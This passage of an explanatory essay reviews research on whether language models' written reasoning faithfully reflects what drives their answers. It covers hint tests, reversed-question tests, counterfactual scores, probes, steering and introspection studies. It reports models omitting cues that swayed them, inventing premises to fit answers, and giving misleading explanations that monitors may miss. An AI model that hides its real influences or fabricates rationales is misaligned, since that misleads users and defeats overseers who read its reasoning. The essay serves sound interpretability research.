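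The graders hardly agree at all about the professor. In 883 cases the panel method accepted a rationale that Sonnet rejected, and in only 2 cases was it the other way round. They gave the same verdict 56.5% of the time, which sounds better than it is. One grader accepted 97.3% and the other 53.9%, so they would have agreed 53.7% of the time even if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is

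(0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. For the marking-system cue it was 0.42.

The choice of grader matters for one of the main claims in *Lie to Me*, that models are least likely to acknowledge social pressure and most likely to acknowledge cues that involve breaking rules. Young suggests that training to reason independently may make it harder for a model to acknowledge deferring to someone. The professor cue is the second least acknowledged of the five according to Sonnet's verdicts, but the most acknowledged according to the panel's. Only the cue about an earlier conversation ranks low with both graders. The order of the models also changes. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first with one grader and seventh with the other, although *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable.

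The same cause probably explains part of the gap between the two figures for DeepSeek-R1. When Claude 3 Opus, an older model, grades R1's reasoning, the disclosure rate is close to the one Chen and colleagues published. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 finds far more disclosure in the same texts.

Both standards have limits. For the shop owner, a passing mention of her enthusiasm is useful because it reminds her to ask again without expressing it. But if the model mentions her enthusiasm, says it has set it aside, and still recommends the lease because of it, the mention falsely reassures her.

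*Beyond What They Say* (2026) shows that a model can mention a misleading suggestion far more often and still be misled just as often. A model that can read images answered questions about 49 pictures of polygons, with a misleading suggestion. The suggestion led it to the wrong answer for 43 pictures, and it mentioned the suggestion in only 4 of those cases. When the suggestion came instead from an earlier annotator, with a warning that it might be wrong, the model still gave the wrong answer for 43 pictures but mentioned the suggestion in 38. The warning raised the disclosure rate from 9% to 88%, so someone reading only the rationales might have thought the model had become more careful.

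### Cues that need working out

The cues in Young's table give the model the answer directly. The model can copy it without writing anything down, just as GPT-4 could add nine-digit numbers without using its written steps. If Korbak and colleagues are right that models have to do long reasoning in the text, a cue that the model has to work out should be more visible in its written reasoning.

In a test described in its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, gave models questions that they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue. A right answer was therefore good evidence that the model had used the clue, so there was less need to correct for answers that changed by chance. When a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the chain that it was doing so. In 11 models from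 six families, other researchers similarly found that simple cues often changed the answer without appearing in the reasoning, while cues that required calculation rarely did so.

Chen and colleagues found low rates of mention for cues that are about as easy as possible to use silently, so their results don't show that models can hide a complicated influence. This is reassuring for someone worried about a model secretly working through a plan.

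This is less reassuring for the shop owner, because a model can respond to a phrase such as "dream come true" without working anything out. The same is true of most things that might improperly sway advice, such as the user's tone, the order in which she lists the options, or the name of an expert. METR's standard is also looser than hers, because a monitor searching a long chain of thought may find signs of a clue that the answer never mentions, and she may see only the answer.

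### Asking the question the other way round

Planted cues are artificial, and a model might treat a line about stolen answer keys differently from anything in a normal request. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for hidden influences without planting cues. They asked models to compare two things and then reversed the comparison. For example, they asked whether Lota, in Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. Unless the areas are equal, one answer must be yes and the other no.

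They wrote 7,400 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. To avoid counting ordinary mistakes, they flagged a pair only if at least 15 of its 20 answers were the same, the model leaned towards yes or no across that whole type of question, and the wrong answers matched that lean.

In one pair of questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films. It answered yes 25 times out of 25 with the films in one order and 23 times out of 25 with them swapped. It did this by giving one of the films different dates, and further checks showed that it didn't know the real date. In other pairs, models measured a city by its centre in one answer and by its wider area in the other, or claimed that American ZIP codes rise from east to west in one answer and from west to east in the other. Each rationale looks fine alone, but none mentions that the wording of the question favours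 a yes.

The first version of the paper flagged between 3% and 19% of the pairs, depending on the model. A later version gives much lower rates for several models, so the examples are better evidence than the percentages. The flagged pairs are also a mixed group. When Arcuschin and colleagues read a sample of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had mostly given the same reasoning both times but failed to reverse the final yes or no, which looks more like a slip at the last step than an invented reason.

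Arcuschin and colleagues also suggest that the wording might affect which facts the model recalls, and that those facts might then produce the answer. The stated facts would then be the model's actual reasons, and the error would be in its recall. The researchers think rationalisation is more likely, partly because the bias is so systematic, but say they haven't settled which causes which. Giving the model more room to think didn't remove the problem. With a short thinking limit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not commit to an answer in at least one of its ten responses on 55% of the questions. With a much longer limit, this fell to 14%, but the model sometimes used the extra length to invent grounds for an answer.

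Users can apply the same method by asking a question in two opposite ways. If a model gives good reasons for signing a lease when asked "Should I sign?" and equally good reasons for refusing when asked "Should I turn it down?", neither set of reasons determined its answer.

### Whether the cue deserved a mention

A rationale must leave some things out, and it isn't obvious that it should mention every influence on the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), a reply to the paper by Barez and colleagues, argues that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A rationale may omit the hint and still correctly report the reasoning that followed.

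Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the cue in at least 80% of their rationales for switched answers. They then replaced the whole chain of thought in those cases with three dots. When the cue was a professor's opinion, this changed roughly 20–40% of one model's answers and generally less than 20% of the other two models' answers. So some of the rationales that fail the hint test contain steps that the answer depends on. They also found that part of a cue's effect can come through reasoning that doesn't mention it. For example, the professor favours C, so the model writes arguments for C, which then lead it to answer C.

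Their other argument is weaker. If models leave out the cue only for lack of space, they reason, giving a model more attempts should produce a mention sooner or later. They define faithful@k as the probability that at least one of k rationales mentions the cue:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of sampled answers that switched, c is the number of those that mention the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For Google's Gemma 3 and the professor cue, this came close to 0.9 with 16 attempts. But the measure rises with k whenever the model mentions the cue at all. A model that mentions it in only 13% of its rationales would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. A user normally reads one rationale rather than sixteen, and the 13% is what matters to her. With two subtler kinds of cue, extra attempts hardly helped, which Zaman and Srivastava accept as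 a sign of real unfaithfulness. In a later version of the paper, Zaman and Srivastava also cover reasoning models and criticise the hint test for adopting a narrow notion of faithfulness.

They are right that omitting a cue doesn't make the rest of a rationale false. But the omission is still a problem for the shop owner, who can't contest an influence that the rationale leaves out.

Even if an expert's opinion is good evidence, a person who answered an exam question on a professor's word would normally be expected to cite the professor. Leaving out an influence is easier to defend when its effect is tiny. If a phrase moves the chance of a recommendation from 50% to 51%, a rationale that dwells on it would mislead by exaggerating its effect.

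### Comparing what moves an answer with what the explanation names

This suggests measuring the size of each influence before asking whether the rationale should have mentioned it. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) does this with counterfactuals, versions of a question that differ in one detail.

In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman, each with some relevant strengths. Across 100 runs, the model chose candidate B 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose candidate A, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in about 85% of runs and age in 62–72%, but never mentioned sex.

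To put a number on the effect of a detail, Matton and colleagues compare the model's answers before and after the change with a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 if the change makes no difference. In the nursing example the model chose A and B with probabilities 0.26 and 0.74 before the swap, and 0.70 and 0.30 after it, so the effect of sex is

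0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42.

They do the same for every detail and average over the changes they tried. Then they record how often the explanations present each detail as a reason, which for sex is 0. The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between the effects and these frequencies. It is close to 1 if the explanations most often name the details that matter most. Suppose that changing the ages or the skills had an effect of only 0.05 each (an invented figure for both), while the explanations named them 65% and 85% of the time. The correlation would then be −0.97, close to the most misleading possible score of −1.

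A second language model lists the details, writes the altered questions and identifies which details each explanation mentions. Because each question has only a few details and running it hundreds of times is expensive, a statistical model pools the results across similar questions. On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave explanations that hid the influence of safety measures described in the question. Matton and colleagues also found explanations that hid social bias. On medical questions, the models made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced their answers.

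The method handles two of the objections to hint tests. It uses details that belong in the question, so nobody can dismiss them as planted, and it doesn't require a rationale to mention details that barely affect the answer. But the model that edits a question may change more than it should, and some details are hard to change alone. Changing a candidate's age, for example, may also change how much experience a reader assumes she has. The score also depends only on whether the explanation names a detail, so a model that cites age but gets the direction of its effect wrong still receives full credit.

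### The result that would settle it

Matton and colleagues ran the closest experiment to the one the shop owner needs, but they used multiple-choice questions and models from 2024 or earlier. To settle the question, someone would have to run a similar comparison on current models with ordinary requests for advice. The experimenter would choose details that people really include, such as a hopeful phrase, an expert's name, the order of the options or a figure for the rent, and run each request many times with and without the detail. People who don't know the results would read the thinking texts and the final answers, and count separately how often each detail appears at all and how often it appears as a reason.

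The important comparison is between requests where a detail changed the recommendation and requests where the same detail was present but made no difference. If the rationales give "dream come true" as a reason in, say, 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, a mention is evidence that the phrase influenced the recommendation, and the lack of one is some evidence that it didn't. If the rate is 30% in both groups, the mentions come from the wording of the request, as in the polygon experiment, and the owner learns nothing from whether a rationale mentions the phrase. A hint test measures only the first group, and a high rate there doesn't show that mentions are a sign of influence, because the rate could be just as high in the second group.

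## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

A hint test can show that something missing from the rationale affected the answer, but not when the model settled on that answer. If a model settles on "sign the lease" before it writes about the rent, its paragraph on the rent is a post hoc rationale, even if every figure is right. If a figure were wrong, correcting it would not change the answer.

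### Four tests on one sum

Researchers use four methods to look for answers settled before the reasoning is written. To see how they differ, consider the four-layer network that starts with 7 and performs the same step ten times, doubling the number and subtracting 3. Suppose it writes the intermediate results 67 and 1,027, then the answer, 4,099.

An experimenter can cut the reasoning short and make the network answer. If it gives 4,099 before it has written anything, it didn't need the text. She can also corrupt a step, such as the 67. If the answer changes to match, the network used that step. If the answer is still 4,099, the network either reached it another way or corrected the mistake.

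Another method uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. The experimenter records the activations on many problems and the answers the model later gives, then trains the probe to predict the answers from the activations. She can then track the predicted answer as the model reasons, without interrupting it.

Finally, she can resample, as Du and colleagues did, and compare how often the model reaches its original answer when it restarts just before a step and just after it. This tests whether the answer is still in doubt, which is different from whether the model could already give it if forced to answer at once. If the network does its sums reliably, it reaches 4,099 every time, whether it starts from the question or from 67, so no step changes its chances of getting there. But unless it has learned the shortcut, it still can't answer without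 writing the steps.

### Forced answers and planted mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the first two tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut chains of thought off early, made the model answer at that point, and recorded how often that answer matched the one it gave after its full reasoning. In a separate experiment, they replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there to an answer. The more often the answer stayed the same, the more post hoc they judged the reasoning to be.

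They summarised the results as the area above a curve that plots the share of matching answers against the share of the reasoning the model has seen. A larger area means that the answer depends more on the written reasoning. The area is 0 if the forced answers all match from the start, and 0.3 if the share of matches rises steadily from 40% to 100%.

According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), Lanham and colleagues found that the amount of post hoc reasoning varied widely, and that larger models tended to be less faithful. We would expect larger models to be less faithful if the working-memory argument is right, since they can solve more problems without writing anything down.

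### Recall questions and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly test recall, and from GPQA Diamond, which need several steps of reasoning. At many points in each chain of thought, they compared three predictions of the model's final answer: one from a probe, one from forcing the model to answer at that point, and one from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text so far and could decline to guess.

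On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the beginning, long before the reader could. On GPQA Diamond, all three began much closer to chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose, where 0 means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions, that model's activations predicted its final choice somewhat earlier than its text did.

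One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python, the probe also gave B the highest probability at first, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38 the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3, which has different syntax, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

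A probe can fail because the model doesn't represent the answer yet or because the probe detects the wrong signal. Boppana and colleagues trained their probe on MMLU alone, and on GPQA Diamond it predicted only about 51% of gpt-oss-120b's answers, averaged over the whole text. But forced answers, which need no training, showed the same difference between easy and hard questions.

The team also examined places where the text changes course, with phrases such as "wait" or "I just realized". If these were only a stylistic habit, they should be equally common at every level of confidence. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, they appeared in 2.0% of steps when the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, and in 4.5% of steps otherwise. The paper's abstract says that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in confidence, but a roughly twofold difference does not support so strong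 a claim. Individual changes of course also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe. The shift tended to come first in some tests and the remark in others, and the pattern changed with the size of the window the researchers used. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but weak evidence that its belief changed at that moment.

### Reading and pushing the answer before the first word

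In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether a probe can find a model's answer before the model has written any reasoning. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

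Their probe is simple enough to write down. They recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", averaged them separately for the questions that the model went on to answer yes and no, and subtracted:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

The probe assigns a higher probability to a yes the more closely the activations for a new question point in the direction w. The table shows the chance that the probe ranks a question the model will answer yes above one it will answer no, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other columns show how often Qwen 2.5 7B changed a correct answer when the experimenters replaced its reasoning with three dots, or with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer.

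| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Answer changed, dots | Answer changed, wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.00 | 6% | 78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 1.00 | 0% | 14% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.96 | 10% | 42% |
| Logical deduction | 0.78 | 10% | 36% |

On anachronisms, the model hardly ever needed its written reasoning to reach an answer, yet it usually abandoned a correct answer when the reasoning supported a different one. Removing the reasoning and corrupting it therefore led to opposite conclusions about the same reasoning, because a model can follow reasoning it doesn't need.

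The near-perfect probe scores don't show that the model had already decided. In one question, the model must say whether a sentence about Ralph speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima is anachronistic. The probe could predict the answer even if the activations represent only that an iPhone is out of place. Cox and colleagues themselves think the probe detects general concepts such as "impossible" rather than a stored answer.

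To test whether this information affects the answer, they used a technique called steering, adding a multiple of w to the activations at every token while the model wrote. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, another abstract of the same work, reports that this reversed more than half of the answers. Adding vectors of the same size in unrelated directions reversed fewer.

Steering also changed the written reasoning. Asked about a sentence in which the footballer Lionel Messi shoots a free throw, a steered model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. It had invented a premise to fit the answer. Another correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then agreed that the sports car was the newest, which didn't follow from its reasoning. Cox and colleagues had a language model classify 200 of the steered texts. It found that 47 had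 only false premises, 40 had only a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both, which may mean that steering had damaged the model's reasoning in general.

The texts that contradict their own conclusions may not show that the answer bypasses the reasoning, because the push continued while the model wrote the answer and may have forced it directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the answer. They also tried gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason at length. On that model, the probe was considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect beyond that of the unrelated pushes. Their results are therefore best read as applying to small models that don't reason at length.

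### A figure of 61.9%

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to measure the mismatch step by step in nine open models on seven sets of problems. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer was already present in the activations and whether it had appeared anywhere in the text so far. For the first check, they used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token as if that layer were the last, and counted the answer as present if its probability was above 30%. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps.

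Suppose a text has ten steps. The answer can be read from the activations from step 3 onward, but it first appears in the text at step 8. The two disagree on steps 3 to 7, so they agree on five of the ten steps, or 50%.

Agreement varied widely around the average. It was 91% for one model on a logic test and 4% for another on a planning test called ProsQA. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it was 89.5% for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), 19.3% for the one with 14 billion and 89.7% for the one with 32 billion. The 14-billion model seems unlikely to reason so differently from the other two, so the measure may reflect something else, such as how each model formats its answers.

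Li and colleagues also report that in 58% of the mismatches they detected, the model had already committed to an answer and carried on writing. But their description of this category requires only that the activations and the text disagree and that the probability of the answer barely moves. A step could fit that description even if the probability stayed near zero, as long as the text had mentioned the right answer in passing. When they replaced the text of steps that fell only in this category, accuracy changed by just 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps did more harm. So there is good evidence that these steps were unnecessary, but weaker evidence that they were unnecessary because the model had already decided.

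One result seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues' *Reasoning Theater*, which suggests that the text tracks the model best on problems that need written reasoning. Agreement tended to be lower where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most (a correlation of −0.42), but this correlation depends heavily on ProsQA. On GPQA Diamond, which both teams used, agreement was between 70% and 81% for every model. Some of that may come from cases where the correct answer was absent from both the activations and the text, which also count as agreement.

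### Which steps changed the outcome

Du and colleagues call the effect of a step its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards good outcomes:

A = Q − V,

where V is the probability that the model reaches its original answer from the text before the step, and Q is the probability once the step is included. They estimated each probability from 50 runs. In their geometry example, the two similar remarks about a possible error had advantages of 0 and about 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

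Steps like the second one are rare. When the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved mathematics problems without its thinking mode, only 1.8% of its steps clearly changed the probability by more than 0.1. Du and colleagues then tested whether a language model could find those steps by reading the text. On a measure that rewards ranking the important steps first, even the best untrained judge scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the estimates. Judges trained for the task did better, but mainly on failed solutions. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained judges ranked highest, 55–60% actually mattered when the final answer was wrong, compared with 8–16% when it was right, where the estimated ceiling was 72%.

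The decisive step may be easier to identify in failed solutions partly because it is often the step where the model states a wrong answer. In a successful solution, a reader can hardly tell from the text which remark made the difference. All the solutions came from small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters), and nearly all concerned mathematics, so larger models' solutions may be easier or harder to read.

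Another of their experiments is closer to the lease example. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 anecdotes in which most readers thought the author had behaved badly, and asked it whether the author was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one step that changed the probable verdict. With a cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the cue 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained such a step. The cue made the outcome nearly certain before the reasoning began. An opening message that calls the shop a dream come true could have the same effect.

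### Leaning towards an answer and checking it

Written reasoning may still matter when an answer appears early in a model's activations, because that answer may be a leaning that the model goes on to check. Similarly, a doctor may suspect measles as soon as she sees a rash and still order a blood test, which is a real check as long as a negative result would change her mind.

The Python question is an example, since the probe's confidence was already 90% before the model found its mistake. Du and colleagues found that when models without a thinking mode answered wrongly, the wrong answer was probable from the first step in only 1–3% of cases, compared with 12% with thinking mode on. Most of those errors became likely only as the model wrote, so the text does more than justify a choice already made.

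Boppana and colleagues also tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept about 97% of the original accuracy. In *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, where most of the team works, they note that if only accuracy matters, it may be rational for a model to keep reasoning when it is already confident. They call such reasoning "performative" but don't mean that the model is deceiving anyone.

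It isn't always good for a model's answer to depend on its written reasoning, though. Tampering with its reasoning made Qwen 2.5 7B give up correct answers about anachronisms. Conversely, Cox and colleagues point out that corruption tests count a model as unfaithful if it gives the right answer to an easy sum despite a planted mistake, even though most users would want the right answer.

A redundant step can still be true. What DeepSeek-R1 wrote about the four meanings of "New World Order" may all have been true, and a reader could use it to check the answer. But the model's remark that it needed to recall the term described its own state, and the probe suggests that this description was wrong. Readers therefore have more reason to distrust a model's comments on its own uncertainty than the facts and figures around them.

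### When the sums come out badly

An experiment could test whether a model is only leaning towards an answer or has already settled on it by changing a detail whose effect appears only after several steps of working. At £400 a day, the shop with £4,900 in monthly costs makes a profit of £300 a month, and at £320 it loses £740. The experimenter would give a model both versions, with the same enthusiastic opening, and run each many times. In some runs the model would have to answer before any reasoning, and in others it would write out its full reasoning first.

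Suppose the forced answer is "sign" in 90% of runs at both levels of takings, so the model's first answer doesn't reflect the difference between a profit and a loss. If the full reasoning leads to "sign" in 90% of runs at £400 but only 20% at £320, the model was checking its first answer and could give it up. If the figures are 90% and 85%, and the written reasoning correctly reports the loss, the model had settled on its answer in advance and fitted its reasoning to it.

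The model might still have calculated the loss silently while it wrote. To rule that out, the experimenter would take the texts for £320, change the written result from a loss of £740 to a profit of £300, and let the model finish. If most of the recommendations changed back to "sign", the written figure was determining them, and an owner who corrected that figure could expect the advice to change.

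## Whether people and models know more about their own reasoning than observers do

Introspective access is knowledge of one's own reasoning that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. Suppose an owner wants to know whether the phrase "dream come true" swayed a model's advice. Asking the model would be much quicker than running an experiment, which might take hundreds of runs. But a friend who had read the same conversation could also guess what swayed the model, so asking it tells the owner more only if it knows more than the friend does.

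To test whether deciders know more about their own reasoning than observers do, researchers compare their explanations. The decider makes some choices and says what drove them, and an observer who sees the same choices says what drove the decider. The researchers work out from the choices which factors mattered, and check whose account is closer. If the observer does just as well, the decider may have been guessing too. Nisbett and Bellows made a similar comparison with the job applicant's file, but their observers never saw the file. Newer experiments give observers much more information.

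### A hundred homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, report five studies with 1,144 people (723 deciders and 421 observers). Each decider made 100 choices between two options, described in a table of nine attributes. In two studies the options were homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

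Someone who keeps choosing the larger home, even on the busier road, cares more about size than traffic. The standard model of such choices gives each attribute a weight w and scores each home a from 0 to 1 on that attribute. The value of a home is then

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉.

Suppose a person choosing between homes gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else 0. A home that scores 0.8 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.62 to her. One that scores 0.5 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen is worth 0.575, so she takes the larger home with the bad kitchen. A program looks for the weights that best fit all 100 of her choices.

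This full calculation was the best fit for only 40% of people. The others took shortcuts. They chose based on a single attribute, gave equal weight to every attribute they cared about, or considered which home was better on each attribute but not by how much. Much of the earlier research had assumed that everyone did the full calculation, so it probably misjudged how well people knew their own methods.

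Afterwards, the deciders said how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each shortcut. The correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Depending on the study, 35% to 47% of deciders described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

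Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to forecast the results for homes. The experts underestimated how well people know which factors matter to them. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. But the experts were almost exactly right about how well people know the way they combine those factors, with an average forecast of 36% for naming the whole method.

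Each observer saw all of one decider's choices and, unlike the deciders, earned a bonus for describing them accurately. The observers' average correlation was still 0.17 lower than the deciders' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Deciders were also 24–35% more likely than observers to name the right method.

The program calculates the fitted weights from the choices alone, so an observer who could do the same calculation in her head would get them all right. The deciders therefore didn't need any evidence that the observers lacked. But they were presumably no better at such calculations, so they probably knew their weights some other way. They may have noticed them while choosing. They may also have relied on memories of flat-hunting, or on a general belief such as "I hate small rooms". If they relied on memories or general beliefs, people with more experience of renting should have been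 more accurate, and so should observers who were demographically similar to their decider. Morris and colleagues found neither pattern, which makes these two explanations less likely but does not rule them out.

### Choices that are easy to report

The experiment made self-knowledge easier than it often is. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, though not that they would have to report it. The table also listed every attribute that could have been a reason, whereas a shopper comparing stockings has no list that includes the position of each pair. So people may be good at reporting how much weight they gave the factors they knew they were considering, but still miss influences that never occurred to them, as Nisbett and Wilson found.

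Accuracy also varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had into themselves, so people's confidence in their self-knowledge is a poor reason to believe their accounts.

Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, suggests that some of this variation comes from attention. People absorbed in a task can miss someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene, though they would easily notice if they were looking for it. He thinks people may miss steps in their own thinking for the same reason, and could learn to notice them. He calls the evidence circumstantial, since most of it comes from therapy and meditation. Running the home-rental task with and without the instruction to pay attention could test the idea.

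### Explanations that help an outsider predict

Mayne and colleagues measured how much a model's explanation helps another model predict its answer to a similar question. For example, one model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will answer about another patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. The predictor guesses once after seeing only the first patient and the first model's answer, and once after also seeing the explanation.

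The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Most of the altered questions came from real records, so the patients and employees in them were plausible. Five predictors made the guesses, and the team averaged their accuracy. The normalised simulatability gain is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

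Suppose the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 78% of the time with them. They improved by 8 points out of a possible 30, so the gain is 8/30, or about 27%. A gain of 100% would mean that the explanations made the predictors always right, and a negative gain would mean that they made the predictions worse.

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11% to 37%. Gains varied at least as much by subject as by model, averaging 43% on questions about diabetes and only 6% on moral dilemmas. They fall short of 100% partly because models can answer the same question differently on different runs. Qwen3-32B's explanations produced a gain of 36%, but even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 78%.

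Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading them. In one of these, GPT-5.2 stated a principle against swerving, which it did not follow when the two groups of pedestrians changed places. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

Some of the misleading explanations that Matton and colleagues studied hid a social bias, but not all misleading explanations do. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading if the altered question changed a person's education or occupation. Changing sex, race or age made almost no difference.

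To compare models with outsiders, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family (Claude 4.5 rather than GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped predictors more in all five families, even when the outside model was stronger. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of gain. If predictors start at 70% accuracy, an advantage of 3 points means about one more correct prediction in 100. The outside models' explanations still provided 88–95% of the benefit.

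### Self-knowledge or resemblance

Mayne and colleagues took this comparison from Binder and colleagues (2024), who trained models to predict facts about their own answers, such as the second character. A second model, trained on the first one's answers, predicted these facts less well. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have some privileged access to their own behaviour. But a model could make these predictions by silently working out its answer and reading off the second character, without necessarily knowing why it would give that answer.

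In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised the further objection that a model might predict itself better than an outsider does just because the outsider is a different kind of model. People from the same village may likewise guess each other's opinions well without access to each other's minds. A fair test therefore needs an observer that closely resembles the model being predicted.

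They used grammar, where one can measure what a model "thinks" without asking it. Take the sentences "The keys to the shop are lost" (S₁) and "The keys to the shop is lost" (S₂). The model's own preference is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability it gives to each sentence. The researchers also asked the model outright which sentence was better, and checked whether its replies matched its own probabilities more closely than those of other models. Some of the 21 open models they tested were near twins, which differed only in the random numbers that started their training.

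The models mostly got the grammar right, whether judged by their replies or by their probabilities. But a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model, or even of other models in the same family. Only unrelated models were a significantly worse match. In a second experiment, on predicting words, Song and colleagues again found no evidence of special access.

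This matters for the comparison by Mayne and colleagues, because all their outside explanations came from models in other families. The small advantage they found for self-explanations could come from the similarity between the explainer and the model being explained. They could check this by getting outside explanations from a very similar model. However, a model may find it harder to report its probabilities for sentences than its reasons for a decision, and the models in the grammar study date from 2024 or earlier. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that newer models have privileged access to how they will behave, though this ability does not transfer easily between tasks. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the results so far mixed.

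### Thor's refrigerator

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models preferences that nobody could guess from common sense. They made up 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Thor, for instance, chose refrigerators and Macbeth chose flats. Each character had random weights on five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 of each character's choices, without stating the weights.

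The models then reported how much each attribute counted, in new conversations that didn't show their choices. Their reports correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 for versions without the training, so the trained models weren't relying on what most people like. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became better at reporting preferences they already had, such as their idea of what Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. For these preferences, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

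This is good evidence that models can state preferences they have only ever acted on. It is weaker evidence of introspection, because training a model to choose like Thor may also train it to describe Thor's tastes, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. They also didn't compare the model with an observer, and another model that read Thor's 50 choices might have estimated his weights just as well.

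### Planting a concept

An experimenter who directly changes a model's activations knows something about its internal state that the text doesn't reveal. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this to test Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded a model's activations on a prompt about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented dust. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

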